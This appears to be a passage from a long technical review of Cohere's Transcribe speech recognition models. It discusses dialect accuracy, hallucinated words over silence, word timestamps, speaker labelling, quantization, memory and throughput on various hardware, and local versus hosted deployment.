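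Native speakers rated the three models from 1 to 5 on accuracy, faithfulness to the dialect and whether English terms appeared in Latin letters. Transcribe Arabic scored highest on all three criteria, and they preferred it to Whisper in 95.8 percent of direct comparisons. For Arabic-accented English, they preferred it to the March model in 77.2 percent of comparisons and to Whisper in 52.6 percent, nearly a tie. Cohere doesn't say how many comparisons it made, but a 95.8 percent preference would be convincing even from a hundred comparisons.

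Cohere achieved this without a reported change to the architecture, which suggests that the March model's trouble with dialects came mostly from its training data. Dropping twelve languages may also have helped, but the published results can't separate the two effects.

Transcribe Arabic still makes about one error for every two words on Casablanca and more than one for every three on SADA. Some of these will be harmless differences in spacing and spelling, since dialects have no standard spelling. Even so, its transcripts of casual conversation are too unreliable to use without checking. Users still have to choose between the Arabic and English tags.

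Cohere's product documentation lists code-switching as supported, but the documentation for the weights warns of "inconsistent performance on code-switched audio". That warning is identical to the one for the March model, so Cohere may have copied it. The examples and ratings suggest a large improvement, at least for English terms within Arabic sentences.

Other developers soon reported lower error rates. *Sada-ASR* (2026) lists Audar-ASR-V1-Turbo as the leaderboard's best entry on 10 October, with an average of 23.17 percent, and reports 17.17 percent for its own system. The scoring may have changed since July, so the size of the improvement over Transcribe Arabic's 25.87 percent is uncertain.

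### Automatic detection in Transcribe 2

Transcribe 2 covers the same fourteen languages as the March model. Cohere announced that the new model has built-in language detection, so users no longer have to specify the language. Local Model Watch, summarizing Cohere's model documentation, reports that users can still set the language themselves and that automatic detection also lets the model accurately transcribe code-switched and dialect speech in clips of at least four seconds.

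A minimum length makes sense because short clips can be ambiguous. "No" could be English, Spanish or Italian, and many languages use "okay". People who dictate short phrases in one language are probably still better off setting the language themselves. When a meeting moves from English to German, users don't have to find the switch by hand if the model detects it.

Local Model Watch also gives Cohere's average error rates on FLEURS across the fourteen languages, which are 2.99 percent for Transcribe 2 and 4.51 percent, or about 50 percent higher, for Transcribe 2 Nano. These averages combine CER for Chinese, Japanese and Korean with WER for the other eleven languages. They can also hide a high error rate in one language. For example, thirteen languages at 2.5 percent and one at 9.4 percent would also average 2.99 percent.

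*Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 an average error rate of 3.25 percent on a selection of FLEURS languages that includes Thai, Filipino and Malay. Transcribe 2 supports none of those three, so comparing its own average with that figure doesn't show which model is more accurate. FLEURS recordings are of people reading prepared sentences in one language at a time, so a low error rate on them is no evidence that Transcribe 2 can transcribe a bilingual meeting.

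## Silence, timestamps and speakers

The March model tends to output words when nobody is speaking, and it can't timestamp words or identify speakers. Cohere Labs lists all three as limitations. They are related because the decoder produces only a sequence of text tokens, with no fixed link to moments in the recording.

### Why the model writes when nobody speaks

To return an empty transcript, the decoder must output the end marker as its first token. It learns this from cross-entropy training only if some training clips have empty transcripts. If every clip contains speech, the correct first token is always part of a word, so training pushes the probability of the end marker at that point towards zero.

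The model can output a word even when no word is likely. Suppose that, for a clip of a humming fan, the decoder gives "you" a probability of 0.03 and the end marker 0.01, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software adds "you" to the transcript because it is the most probable token, and the decoder continues from there as it would with any other text.

Cross-attention doesn't reliably prevent this. Its weights add up to 1, so it passes on a mix of the encoder's vectors even if none of them represents speech. *MondegreensEval* examines a related problem, in which the language patterns a decoder has learned override unclear sound. It uses 190 pairs of phrases that sound nearly the same but differ in meaning.

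Empty transcripts are rare in training data because developers usually cut recordings down to the parts with speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) searched two collections for clips that made a recognizer repeat itself or write words where there was no speech. Such clips made up 0.41 percent of GigaSpeech (podcasts and YouTube videos cut to speech) and 54.7 percent of AudioSet (uncut YouTube audio). Cohere hasn't said whether Transcribe's training data included any empty transcripts.

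The invented text often comes from a small set of phrases. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) describes a user's report that Whisper turns complete silence into the Arabic for "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". In German, another user got a subtitle credit for the broadcaster ZDF. Whisper probably learned these phrases from videos whose subtitles continued after the speech had stopped. Transcribe may invent different phrases, since Cohere trained it on other data.

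Some other recognizers can represent silence more directly. A CTC model outputs a token or a "blank" for each of the encoder's vectors, and the software then removes the blanks. Even ordinary speech produces many blanks, so the model learns to output them throughout training. For a silent clip, it only has to output a blank for every vector.

### How often it happens

Cohere gives no measured rate for how often the March model writes words when a clip contains no speech. The closest available figures are for other encoder-decoder models. Zolkepli ran 1,810 clips without speech through Whisper and versions of it fine-tuned for Malay. The table gives the percentage of clips for which each model wrote at least one word.

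| Recording | Clips | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper large-v3-turbo | Malay version of turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room noise | 42 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 16.7 |
| Music | 600 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 31.0 |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9 | 80.7 | 9.3 |

The turbo model has only four decoder layers, half as many as Transcribe, so a small decoder is no protection.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. If a lone full stop counts, both of the original Whisper models fail on every clip. The rates also depend on the recordings and settings used. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a much lower rate for large-v3, 40.3 percent, from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025).

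Models also invent words when someone is speaking. For Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, annotators listened to 3,611 short clips from company earnings calls and marked text that didn't correspond to any sound in the recording. The team had chosen clips on which seven models disagreed, so the rates are much higher than in normal use:

| Model | Clips with invented text (%) | Clips with looping (%) |
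|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8 | 0.5 |
| Canary-1B | 33.6 | 0.9 |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4 | 3.1 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 33.7 | 0.2 |

Canary-1B-Flash is the version of Canary with a small decoder and a larger encoder, which makes it the closest to Transcribe's design. It invented text slightly less often than the original Canary but looped (repeated a word or phrase over and over) more than three times as often.

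Parakeet ties its output to the encoder's vectors much as CTC does, yet it hallucinated text as often as Canary. Most of its hallucinations were minor, such as "okay" or "thank you", and it hardly ever looped. Tying text to the audio therefore seems to limit the length of hallucinations without preventing them.

WER is a poor way to find these errors. Some of the clips with invented text had a WER of only 6.25 percent, or one error in 16 words. Soniox's *Hallucinations in speech recognition* points out that a misheard word often looks slightly wrong, while a hallucination is grammatical and gives no such clue.

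### Putting a speech detector in front

Cohere recommends placing a noise gate or voice activity detection (VAD) before the model. A noise gate mutes all sound below a chosen loudness. It removes the faint hum of an empty room, but it lets through loud noises such as a blender and may mute someone who speaks softly.

A gate that only mutes the sound may not be enough for Transcribe, because normalization amplifies the faint dither even in a completely silent clip, and the encoder then receives noise at full strength. Skipping silent clips is safer.

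VAD tries to recognize speech by its sound pattern. A typical system works like this:

1. It divides the recording into frames of a few hundredths of a second.
2. A small neural network gives each frame a probability of containing speech.
3. The software marks frames above a threshold, such as 0.5, as speech.
4. It joins stretches separated by very short pauses, drops isolated blips, and adds a little audio at both ends so that soft first and last sounds survive.
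5. It sends only these stretches to Transcribe. If there are none, it returns an empty transcript without running the model.

A higher threshold removes more noise but also more speech. Suppose a mumbled "yes" gets a speech probability of 0.4 and a cough gets 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 removes both before they reach Transcribe, so the "yes" is missing from the transcript. A threshold of 0.3 keeps both, and Transcribe may turn the cough into a word. A threshold between 0.35 and 0.4 would keep only the "yes", but the probabilities will differ in another recording.

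If a VAD system lets through 3 percent of silent clips and the recognizer writes words for 80 percent of those, about 2.4 percent of silent clips still produce text. The figure could be higher because the noises that get past the detector are probably the ones that sound most like speech. VAD also can't stop the recognizer from inventing words in the middle of real speech, and its cuts can cause the false sentence breaks that the Foundry Local developer reported.

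### Training a model to stay silent

Developers can also address the problem by including audio without speech in the training data, as they did for Canary and the Malay models in Zolkepli's test. The Malay version of turbo wrote far fewer words over noise, but it also lost real speech. It recovered only 41.1 percent of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8 percent for Whisper large-v3, and returned nothing for 58 percent of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase. Its WER on LibriSpeech's clean test was 10.6 percent, three times that of the original turbo model. It had apparently learned to write less in general, although its specialization in Malay may explain some of the losses.

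To fix this, Zolkepli collected phrases that Whisper tends to invent and had a speech synthesizer say them. The model then trained on clips without speech, where the correct transcript was empty, and on clips where a voice did say "thank you for watching". In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the spoken phrases, including them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for one of the 42 room noise clips (2.4 percent) and recovered 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases. But on a separate set of real recordings without voices, it still wrote words 47.8 percent of the time, down from 99.9 percent.

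Fine-tuning only a few attention heads may be enough in some models. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) masked the self-attention heads in Whisper large-v3's decoder to find which ones contribute to hallucinations. Three of the 20 heads caused over 75 percent of the hallucinations, and the team fine-tuned those three on audio without speech. A developer could try the same with Transcribe's open weights.

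Transcribe 2 seems to hallucinate much less than its predecessor on audio without speech. Local Model Watch reports Cohere's results on HushBench, which measures how often models do this. Transcribe 2 scored 0.00 percent and Transcribe 2 Nano scored 0.61 percent. If the score is a share of clips, Nano hallucinated on about one clip in 164.

A model that scores zero errors on n independent clips could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence), or about 1 percent for 300 clips. The zero score can't be compared directly with Zolkepli's figures for Whisper, because the recordings and scoring may differ.

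As Zolkepli notes, a model that never wrote anything would get a perfect score on such a test. Transcribe 2's low WER on ordinary speech shows that it does transcribe speech. But the tests behind that WER contain few clips of someone quietly saying only "yes", so the WER would barely rise if the model often left such clips blank. A company that relies on short spoken answers should test for this before removing its VAD, which also saves computing time by skipping silence.

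### When each word occurs

Subtitles need a time for each word or phrase, and so does a search tool that jumps to the right point in a meeting. The March model's software has the start time of each 35-second piece, but the decoder's output doesn't give the position of words within it.

In a CTC model, each token comes from a particular vector. If "Dana" first appears at the twelfth vector, and each vector covers 80 milliseconds, the word starts about 0.9 seconds into the clip. This estimate is approximate because CTC training rewards the right tokens in the right order and doesn't require exact timing.

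**Forced alignment.** Users of the March model can get word times from a second model. Forced alignment takes the finished transcript as given and finds the most probable way to spread its sounds or letters over the recording. Suppose the word is "no" and the second model gives these probabilities for four frames of 20 milliseconds:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
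| n | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The "n" has to come first, so there are three ways to divide the frames. Giving the "n" one frame has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.11. Two frames give 0.45 and three give 0.19. The most probable boundary is therefore after the second frame, at 40 milliseconds.

For a whole transcript there are far too many divisions to try one by one. The software instead builds up the best score step by step:

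A(t, j) = ln pₜ(j) + max[A(t − 1, j), A(t − 1, j − 1)]

Here pₜ(j) is the probability of the j-th sound at frame t, and A(t, j) is the best score for the first t frames if frame t belongs to that sound. The two options inside the brackets are staying on the same sound and moving on from the previous one. The software then traces the best choices back from the end.

Forced alignment has to place every word in the transcript, even one that nobody said. An unusually low score can reveal such a word, so alignment is a useful check for hallucinations. If Transcribe has left out an "um", the timestamps of the neighbouring words may include the time it took. The alignment model also has to support the language, and if it works with letters, the software has to spell out "9" before the model can place it.

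**Cross-attention.** The other method uses the decoder's cross-attention weights. When the decoder outputs "Dana", some attention heads should give most of their weight to the encoder vectors for the part of the audio where the name is spoken. The software collects these weights for every token and finds the path through them that only moves forward in time. This method doesn't need a second model, but someone has to identify the heads that follow the speech. Each encoder vector also contains information from elsewhere in the clip, so the highest weight may not fall exactly on the word.

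Fast attention code also creates a practical obstacle because it doesn't save the attention weights. *CrisperWhisper 2.0 GGML*, which documents a converted Whisper model with word timing, describes running the decoder a second time with slower code to get them.

Training can make the cross-attention weights more reliable for timing. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* reports that, on speech with fillers and restarts, fine-tuning cross-attention for timing gave better word timestamps than forced alignment.

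Transcribe 2 generates timestamps itself, using two output components called timestamp heads (unrelated to attention heads). According to Local Model Watch, it can produce a transcript with word times, or align a text with a recording, in a single encoder pass. The encoder does most of the arithmetic, so this should take much less computation than running a second large model.

### Verbatim and clean transcripts

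Transcribe 2 has a verbatim mode that keeps repetitions and filler words and a clean mode that drops them. For example, if a speaker says "The, the meeting with, um, Dana starts at nine," clean mode removes the second "the" and the "um." A court reporter or a linguist may need verbatim mode, while most people dictating an email want clean mode.

The March model offers no such choice, so its style depends on the transcripts it learned from. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* argues that recognizers already contain both styles and mainly need a way to select one. It used special tokens in the decoder's prompt and trained on pairs of verbatim and cleaned-up transcripts. Although the training was only in English, the score for finding fillers and restarts in German rose from 10 to 79 percent. (The score, F1, combines how many of them the model finds with how many of its finds are correct.)

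### Who said what

Diarization usually requires a separate system. It finds the stretches of speech, turns each into a vector that describes the voice, and groups similar vectors as one speaker. Combining the result with a transcript from the March model is awkward, because matching words with speakers requires word times, which the model doesn't provide. Users can add times by forced alignment, or cut the recording wherever the speaker changes and transcribe each turn separately, which gives the model less context. uv-scripts, a collection of ready-made transcription programs, uses Transcribe for plain text and switches to another model, MOSS, for speaker labels and times.

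The developer syvai has fine-tuned the March model to produce timestamps and speaker labels. The prompt already has settings for both, which Cohere may have taken from Canary without training the model to use them. For each turn, the fine-tuned version writes a speaker token, a start time, the words and an end time. It has eight speaker tokens and 300 time tokens, one for every tenth of a second up to 30 seconds. The token list grew by 300, from 16,384 to 16,684, so the speaker tokens were probably already in Cohere's list as unused placeholders.

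The small training set had 19,928 overlapping clips from the AMI meeting recordings (roughly 80 hours of distinct audio) and 11,813 artificial conversations assembled from LibriSpeech. This was enough to produce working speaker labels, which suggests that Transcribe's encoder already kept information about voices.

Each clip can be at most 30 seconds long, and the first speaker in one clip may be the second in the next. For longer recordings, syvai's software uses 28-second windows that overlap by two seconds. A separate model with 12 million parameters turns each turn into a voice vector, and the software merges turns whose vectors are close enough:

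distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

Vectors that point in the same direction have a distance of 0. The suggested limit is 0.45. A lower limit helps separate similar voices, and a higher one keeps noise from splitting one person into two. In a two-minute clip of a town hall meeting, the software distinguished the main speaker from the host across five windows, but gave short interjections from the audience their own labels.

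The model was fine-tuned only on English clips with at most four speakers, and syvai warns that accuracy drops with more people talking over each other. Without a penalty on repeated tokens, the model sometimes gets stuck on one speaker label. One of the sample transcripts is entirely in capitals with no punctuation, so the fine-tuning may have damaged the formatting.

syvai doesn't report a diarization error rate, the usual measure of quality:

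DER = (missed speech + false speech + speech given to the wrong person) / total speech

All the terms are durations. If a system misses 12 of 600 seconds of speech, assigns 30 to the wrong speaker and marks 18 seconds of noise as speech, the rate is 60/600, or 10 percent. Without such a figure, it is hard to say whether the fine-tuned model is better than a separate diarization system.

Transcribe 2 apparently still lacks diarization, since neither Cohere's list of new built-in features nor Local Model Watch's list of outputs includes speaker labels. The word timestamps make it easier to add a separate diarization system, because software can assign each word to whoever was speaking at that time. When two people talk at once, timestamps alone aren't enough to determine who said each word.

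## Running the model on one's own hardware

Cohere told VentureBeat that Transcribe has a manageable footprint on local GPUs (graphics processors). The model does fit in the memory of an inexpensive gaming card, with room to spare. Its speed on such a card is less certain, because Cohere's best-known speed figure comes from a data-center GPU that handles many recordings at once.

### How much memory it needs

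Transcribe has about 2.07 billion weights, which take up 8.3 gigabytes at 32 bits each or 4.1 gigabytes at 16 bits. The software also needs memory for the spectrogram, the vectors that pass between layers, and the decoder's stored keys and values.

OpenASR's *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026* documents a version of the model for a speech program that runs without Python, and gives the peak memory use of three builds. The 32-bit row comes from OpenVoiceOS' files, and its peak memory figure is an estimate.

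| Bits per weight | File size (GB) | Peak memory (GB) | Difference (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.3 | about 9.5 | – |
| 16 | 4.14 | 5.12 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 2.42 | 3.42 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 2.49 | 0.98 |

Working memory is about one gigabyte in all three measured builds. Local Model Watch estimates total memory by adding 20 percent to the size of the weights, which gives 4.8 gigabytes for Transcribe 2 at 16 bits. That rule works reasonably well at 16 bits, but for OpenASR's 4-bit build it would leave only 0.3 gigabytes for working memory.

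A graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, such as NVIDIA's RTX 4060, can run the model at 16-bit precision but not at 32-bit. A 12-gigabyte card can run it at 32-bit, though there is little reason to. On a 24-gigabyte card, the 16-bit model leaves about 19 gigabytes free for other programs or for transcribing many clips at once.

Each additional clip needs its own working memory. The largest item is probably the output of the first convolution, which turns a 35-second clip into 1,750 columns of 64 bands in 256 channels. At 16 bits per value, this output takes up 57 megabytes per clip, or 3.7 gigabytes for 64 clips. Together with the weights, it would fill an 8-gigabyte card, so the card's owner would have to process fewer clips at a time.

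Dell's catalog of Hugging Face models lists only servers with H100 or H200 GPUs as compatible with Cohere Labs' model. These are the servers Dell sells for this purpose, but the model's measured peak memory use is far below the memory they provide.

### Storing the weights with fewer bits

Quantization stores each weight as a small whole number, together with a scale shared by a group of weights. In a simple 8-bit version, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127. The software finds the largest weight in the group, ignoring signs, and computes

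s = max|w| / 127, q = round(w / s)

It stores q for each weight and s once for the group. To use a weight, it multiplies the two, and the result differs from the original by at most half of s. With 4 bits, the whole numbers run only from −7 to 7, so the steps are about 18 times as large:

| Original weight | 8 bits: stored | 8 bits: recovered | 4 bits: stored | 4 bits: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
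| 0.508 | 127 | 0.508 | 7 | 0.508 |
| −0.252 | −63 | −0.252 | −3 | −0.218 |
| 0.031 | 8 | 0.032 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

The 4-bit version rounds the two smallest weights to zero. This does limited damage because each output of a matrix adds up more than a thousand products, and many of the rounding errors cancel out. Practical 4-bit formats also divide the weights into small groups and store an offset for each, which makes the steps finer.

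Because the scales also take up space, OpenASR's 8-bit format averages 8.5 bits per weight and its 4-bit format averages 4.5, which would give files of 2.20 and 1.16 gigabytes. The actual files are larger, and their sizes would match if the converter left about 12 percent of the weights at 16 bits. Those may be the matrices in the encoder's convolution modules, which make up 11.4 percent of the model.

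### What quantization costs in accuracy

OpenASR found that its 8-bit and 4-bit builds produced the same transcript as its 16-bit build on one 11-second clip of John F. Kennedy. If this is the clip that developers commonly use to test speech software, it contains 22 words from his inaugural address, including "ask not what your country can do for you". If quantization changed one word in eight, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no change in 22 words. The sentence is also so famous that the decoder may be able to complete it from very little sound.

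OpenVoiceOS tested its conversions of the model on four FLEURS clips, two in English and two in Portuguese. The 32-bit conversion produced the same tokens as the original software on all four clips, and the 8-bit conversion did so on two. The differences OpenVoiceOS describes are an unnecessary comma and a misspelled rare name. The English leaderboard would count only the misspelling as an error.

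Two matches out of four are compatible with a true match rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. In the same test, when OpenVoiceOS quantized only the encoder, three of the four transcripts changed, one more than when it quantized the decoder as well. Quantizing less of the model is unlikely to make it less accurate in general, so the difference is probably due to chance in such a small sample.

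The four clips total 49 seconds, or roughly 120 words. If quantization raised WER by 0.2 points, it would add one error in every 500 words, which would not show up in most tests of this size. If it introduced errors in 0.6 percent of words and corrected errors in 0.4 percent, a test would need about 10,000 words, or a little over an hour of speech, to clearly distinguish the 0.2-point increase from chance.

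Users can run such a test on their own recordings without writing a full reference transcript. They can transcribe an hour of speech with both builds, use software to mark where the transcripts differ, and listen only to those passages. Until someone does this, the 16-bit build is the safer choice on any card with enough memory. OpenASR recommends the 8-bit build by default and the 4-bit build for machines with little memory.

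### Throughput and waiting time

Throughput is the amount of audio a machine processes per second, and latency is how long one user waits for a transcript. A system can have high throughput and still make each user wait a long time.

The leaderboard's RTFx of 525 measures throughput. Srivastav and colleagues ran models on batches of 64 clips, or smaller batches when 64 didn't fit in the A100's 80 gigabytes of memory. They don't list each model's batch size, but Transcribe is small enough that it probably ran with 64.

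A batch of 64 clips, each 20 seconds long, contains 1,280 seconds of audio and takes 2.4 seconds to transcribe at an RTFx of 525. That averages 0.04 seconds per clip, but if the server returns the transcripts together, every user waits 2.4 seconds, plus the time it takes for enough recordings to arrive.

With a single clip, the wait is shorter but the processor is mostly idle. The speed Speech Technology reports, up to 525 minutes of audio per minute, applies only to large batches on similar hardware. At that speed, the four-second sentence about Dana would take 8 milliseconds. Transcribing it alone probably takes closer to 50, because the decoder has to run about a dozen times in sequence and each run usually takes a few milliseconds.

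A long recording can benefit from batching even if there is only one user. The software cuts it into pieces of up to 35 seconds, and the processor can transcribe many of them side by side. Srivastav and colleagues measured an RTFx of 418 on recordings longer than 30 seconds, at which an hour takes about 9 seconds. Cohere Labs also points to nano-cohere-transcribe, a separate program that transcribed 18 minutes of audio in 2.36 seconds, an RTFx of about 460. It doesn't name the hardware, so the figure is of little use for planning. (The program runs the March model and has nothing to do with Transcribe 2 Nano.)

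The leaderboard does allow a check of Cohere's claim that Transcribe has three times the throughput of similarly sized competitors:

| Model | RTFx | Transcribe's speed relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 148 | 3.5 times |
| Whisper large-v3 | 146 | 3.6 times |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | 280 | 1.9 times |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 418 | 1.3 times |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 3,330 | 0.16 times |

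The claim is right for Qwen3-ASR and Whisper but overstates Transcribe's speed advantage over the other two models with more than a billion parameters, so Cohere Labs' "up to three times faster" is more accurate. Parakeet, which is much smaller and doesn't use a Transformer decoder, is over six times as fast as Transcribe but makes about 17 percent more errors in English. It is the more efficient choice for someone with a huge archive and modest accuracy needs.

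### Desktop processors, Apple chips and consumer cards

The table shows how much the speed depends on the hardware and on how it is measured. The third column gives seconds of computing per second of audio, so lower is faster.

| Hardware | Test | Computing per second of audio | RTFx |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | Short clips, up to 64 at once | 0.002 | 525 |
| Huawei Atlas A2 | 100 clips averaging 4.4 seconds | 0.107 | 9.4 |
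| Apple M1, graphics part, 8 bits | One 11-second clip | 0.11 | 9 |
| AMD Ryzen 5 7600, 8 bits | Four clips of 6.5 to 16.4 seconds | 0.19 | 5 |
| Apple M1, main processor, 8 bits | One 11-second clip | 0.32 | 3 |

The Huawei figure comes from a guide to running Cohere Labs' speech models on Huawei's Ascend processors. The Atlas A2 is data-center hardware with 64 gigabytes of memory, but its RTFx is about the same as a 2020 laptop chip's. The clips were very short, and the software presumably processed them one at a time, leaving most of the processor's capacity unused. The guide recommends testing short recordings, long recordings and simultaneous requests separately before choosing a configuration.

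On the M1's GPU, the 11-second clip took about 1.2 seconds to transcribe, an RTFx of about 9, which is fast enough for dictation. At the Ryzen's average rate, the four-second sentence would take about 0.8 seconds, a delay most people would notice but tolerate. An hour-long meeting would take about 11 minutes at the same rate, which is acceptable for overnight jobs but too slow for someone who needs the notes immediately.

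Fewer bits don't always make the model faster. On the Ryzen, the 8-bit build took an average of 0.19 seconds per second of audio, compared with 0.30 for the 32-bit build, but the 32-bit build was slightly faster on the shortest clip. On the M1's CPU, OpenASR's 8-bit build took 0.32 seconds and its 16-bit build took 0.26, while on the GPU all three builds took 0.10 or 0.11. The encoder probably accounts for most of the computation there. Quantization reduces the data the chip has to fetch but not the number of multiplications, and the software first has to unpack the weights.

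**Consumer graphics cards.** Cohere's launch announcement gives no speed for a consumer card, but the speed can be estimated from a card's specifications. An RTX 4060 reads about 272 gigabytes per second from memory and can do very roughly 15 trillion 16-bit multiplications per second. For a 35-second clip with 120 tokens, the decoder has to read 32 gigabytes of weights, which takes at least 0.12 seconds. The encoder's 830 billion multiplications take at least 0.06 seconds. The clip therefore takes at least about 0.18 seconds to transcribe, which is an RTFx of at most around 200 for one clip at a time.

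Real software rarely gets near such limits, but even at a quarter of that speed, an hour of audio would take a little over a minute. A company with 100 hours of calls per day could transcribe them in about two hours on one inexpensive card.

Indirect evidence suggests that a top consumer card is in the same speed range as the A100. Żelasko and colleagues measured an RTFx of 345 for Canary-1B on an RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card with the same kind of chip as the RTX 4090, while Srivastav and colleagues list the same model at 235 on the A100. The two groups used different software and recordings, so this doesn't prove that the Ada card is faster.

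The main processor and graphics processor in Apple's computers share memory, so a Mac with 16 gigabytes can run the 16-bit model without a separate graphics card. Cohere Labs lists mlx-audio, a speech library for Apple chips, among the supported programs.

Converting the model for a new platform can fail for reasons unrelated to its weights. Alex-Wengg (2026), in *Add Cohere Transcribe 03-2026 ASR integration*, proposed adding the model to FluidAudio, a speech toolkit for Apple devices, through Apple's Core ML software. On a test version of macOS 26.5, the encoder's output contained values around 10²¹ when run in the app, but the same file produced values between about −1.2 and 1.6 in Python. Alex-Wengg attributed the difference to a bug in the operating system.

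An automated code review found another mistake in the proposal. The proposed code accepted a language setting but never passed it to the decoder, so choosing French would have had no effect. The project closed the proposal without adding the code. Users of a conversion should compare its transcripts with the original software's on a few clips in each language they need, as OpenVoiceOS did for English and Portuguese.

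Cohere Labs links to a demonstration that runs in a web browser using WebGPU, a standard that gives web pages access to the graphics processor. Cohere Labs doesn't say how fast the demonstration runs. The browser has to download the weights first, and even a file the size of OpenASR's 4-bit build would take two minutes at 100 megabits per second.

The list of supported software includes an iPhone app and an Android app, but it's unclear from the list whether they run the model on the phone. The 4-bit build's memory use peaks at 2.5 gigabytes, which would fit in a recent phone with 8 gigabytes, although the operating system might close other apps to make room.

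### Serving many users at once

Cohere Labs recommends vLLM for running the model on a server that accepts recordings at any time, such as one a company provides for its staff. Programs send a recording to the server and get the text back. The server uses the same address format as OpenAI's transcription service, so some existing software needs few changes.

vLLM was designed for language models, and one of its main techniques is continuous batching. In simple batching, the server starts a group of requests together and waits for the longest one before it starts the next group. In continuous batching, a new request takes the place of each finished one straight away. This suits a decoder, where one transcript may need 10 tokens and another 120.

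According to Cohere, vLLM padded every encoder input to a fixed length, so the encoder wasted computation on shorter recordings. If that length were 35 seconds, for example, the encoder would process 140 seconds of input for four recordings lasting 4, 8, 15 and 35 seconds. The recordings contain only 62 seconds of audio, so more than half of the encoder's work would be on padding.

Cohere changed this in three steps:

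1. The scheduler, which decides what the processor does next, can now run encoder requests of different lengths at the same time.
2. The software pads the clips in a batch only as far as it has to. Convolutions work on a regular table, so some padding remains. vLLM's code for Transcribe extends each clip in a batch to the length of the longest one. Clips of 14 and 15 seconds together waste very little, while clips of 4 and 35 seconds waste a lot.
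3. After the encoder, the software removes the padding and stores the vectors of all the clips end to end. This is the packed form.

In the example, the four clips have 50, 100, 188 and 438 vectors. Padding them to the same length would take 4 × 438 = 1,752 positions, but the packed list has only 776. The software also stores where each clip begins, here at positions 0, 50, 150 and 338. The decoder uses FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention that can read a packed list directly and keeps each transcript's cross-attention within its own clip.

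Cohere reports that these changes together raise Transcribe's throughput by up to two times, but doesn't say which processor it used, how long the recordings were or how many requests ran at once. The gain must depend heavily on the recordings' lengths. Removing all the padding in the example would cut the encoder's input by a factor of 2.3, but a server that receives only 30- to 35-second pieces of long meetings has little padding to remove. Someone who transcribes one file at a time would gain little from the batching changes. Cohere contributed the code to vLLM, so other speech models can use it.

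The commands from Cohere Labs start vLLM with an option that lets it run code downloaded with the model. A company with strict security rules should review that code and use one fixed version of it. The Ascend guide warns that the server may run out of memory at startup if the maximum sequence length is too high, because the attention mask grows with the square of that length. The guide suggests starting at 4,096, which is still more than the March model's decoder can use.

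### Licence, access and privacy

Local Model Watch notes that the Apache 2.0 licence requires anyone who passes on the weights to include the licence text and state what they changed. OpenASR, for example, keeps Cohere's copyright notice and states that it only converted the format and quantized the weights. The licence also covers patents.

Hugging Face requires users to request access to Cohere's own copy of the model. This is a small obstacle for a person, but it can break an automated installation that has no access token. The licence allows others to publish copies, so the requirement isn't a legal restriction on the weights. It doesn't seem to have put many people off, since Hugging Face has counted about 530,000 downloads of the March model in a single month.

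Once downloaded, the model works without an internet connection. The Ascend guide recommends storing the weights locally and switching off the software's access to Hugging Face. Recordings of patients, clients or employees can then stay on a company's own machines.

Dictation apps can offer the same protection to individuals. McLauchlan (2026), in *Superwhisper partners with Cohere for all-Canadian voice-to-text AI*, reports that the dictation app Superwhisper added Transcribe in July and that, according to the company, users can run it on their laptops or phones without sending data to a foreign-owned cloud. Superwhisper plans to replace Parakeet with Cohere's model as its standard local option, and its head of go-to-market, Nico DiPlacido, cited the low error rate for a model that runs on consumer hardware. Parakeet has much higher throughput, but that probably matters less for a few seconds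 of speech than for an archive.

Running a speech model locally keeps only the step from sound to text on the device. If an app then sends the transcript to a hosted language model to turn it into an email, the words still leave the device. McLauchlan also reports that Superwhisper will connect to Cohere's workplace systems so that it can use a customer's work data when it writes. Whether that data stays private depends on where those systems run.

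Renting a machine is another compromise. uv-scripts' *Transcription* provides a ready-made program that runs Transcribe through Hugging Face's rental service on an NVIDIA L4, a data-center card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The user chooses the software and doesn't have to buy a card, but has to put the recordings on someone else's computers.

### When a hosted service makes more sense

Cohere's free API, which Cohere Labs says is for experiments, limits the number of requests and the size of files. It suits someone who wants to try the model on a few difficult recordings before buying hardware.

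For heavier use, Cohere offers a dedicated installation called Model Vault. Cohere charges for each hour an instance runs, regardless of how much audio it processes, which favours customers who keep an instance busy. It offers discounts for longer commitments and asks customers to contact its sales team. At the leaderboard's long-recording speed of 418 times real time, 100 hours of calls take about 14 minutes, so an instance that ran all day to process them would be idle 99 percent of the time.

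The same is true of an expensive card in a company's own server room. For a moderate daily backlog, a consumer card or even a desktop processor may be enough if nobody is waiting for the result. A dedicated data-center processor makes more sense when many people need transcripts within a second or two, or when a large archive has to be transcribed quickly. Running one's own server also takes staff time for updates, monitoring and the speech detector that the March model needs.

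### Transcribe 2 Nano

Transcribe 2 Nano has 450 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the March model. Its weights take up 0.9 gigabytes at 16 bits and would take up less than 0.5 gigabytes at 8 bits, not counting working memory. It is therefore much better suited to phones and older laptops than the larger models, which would leave less memory for other programs.

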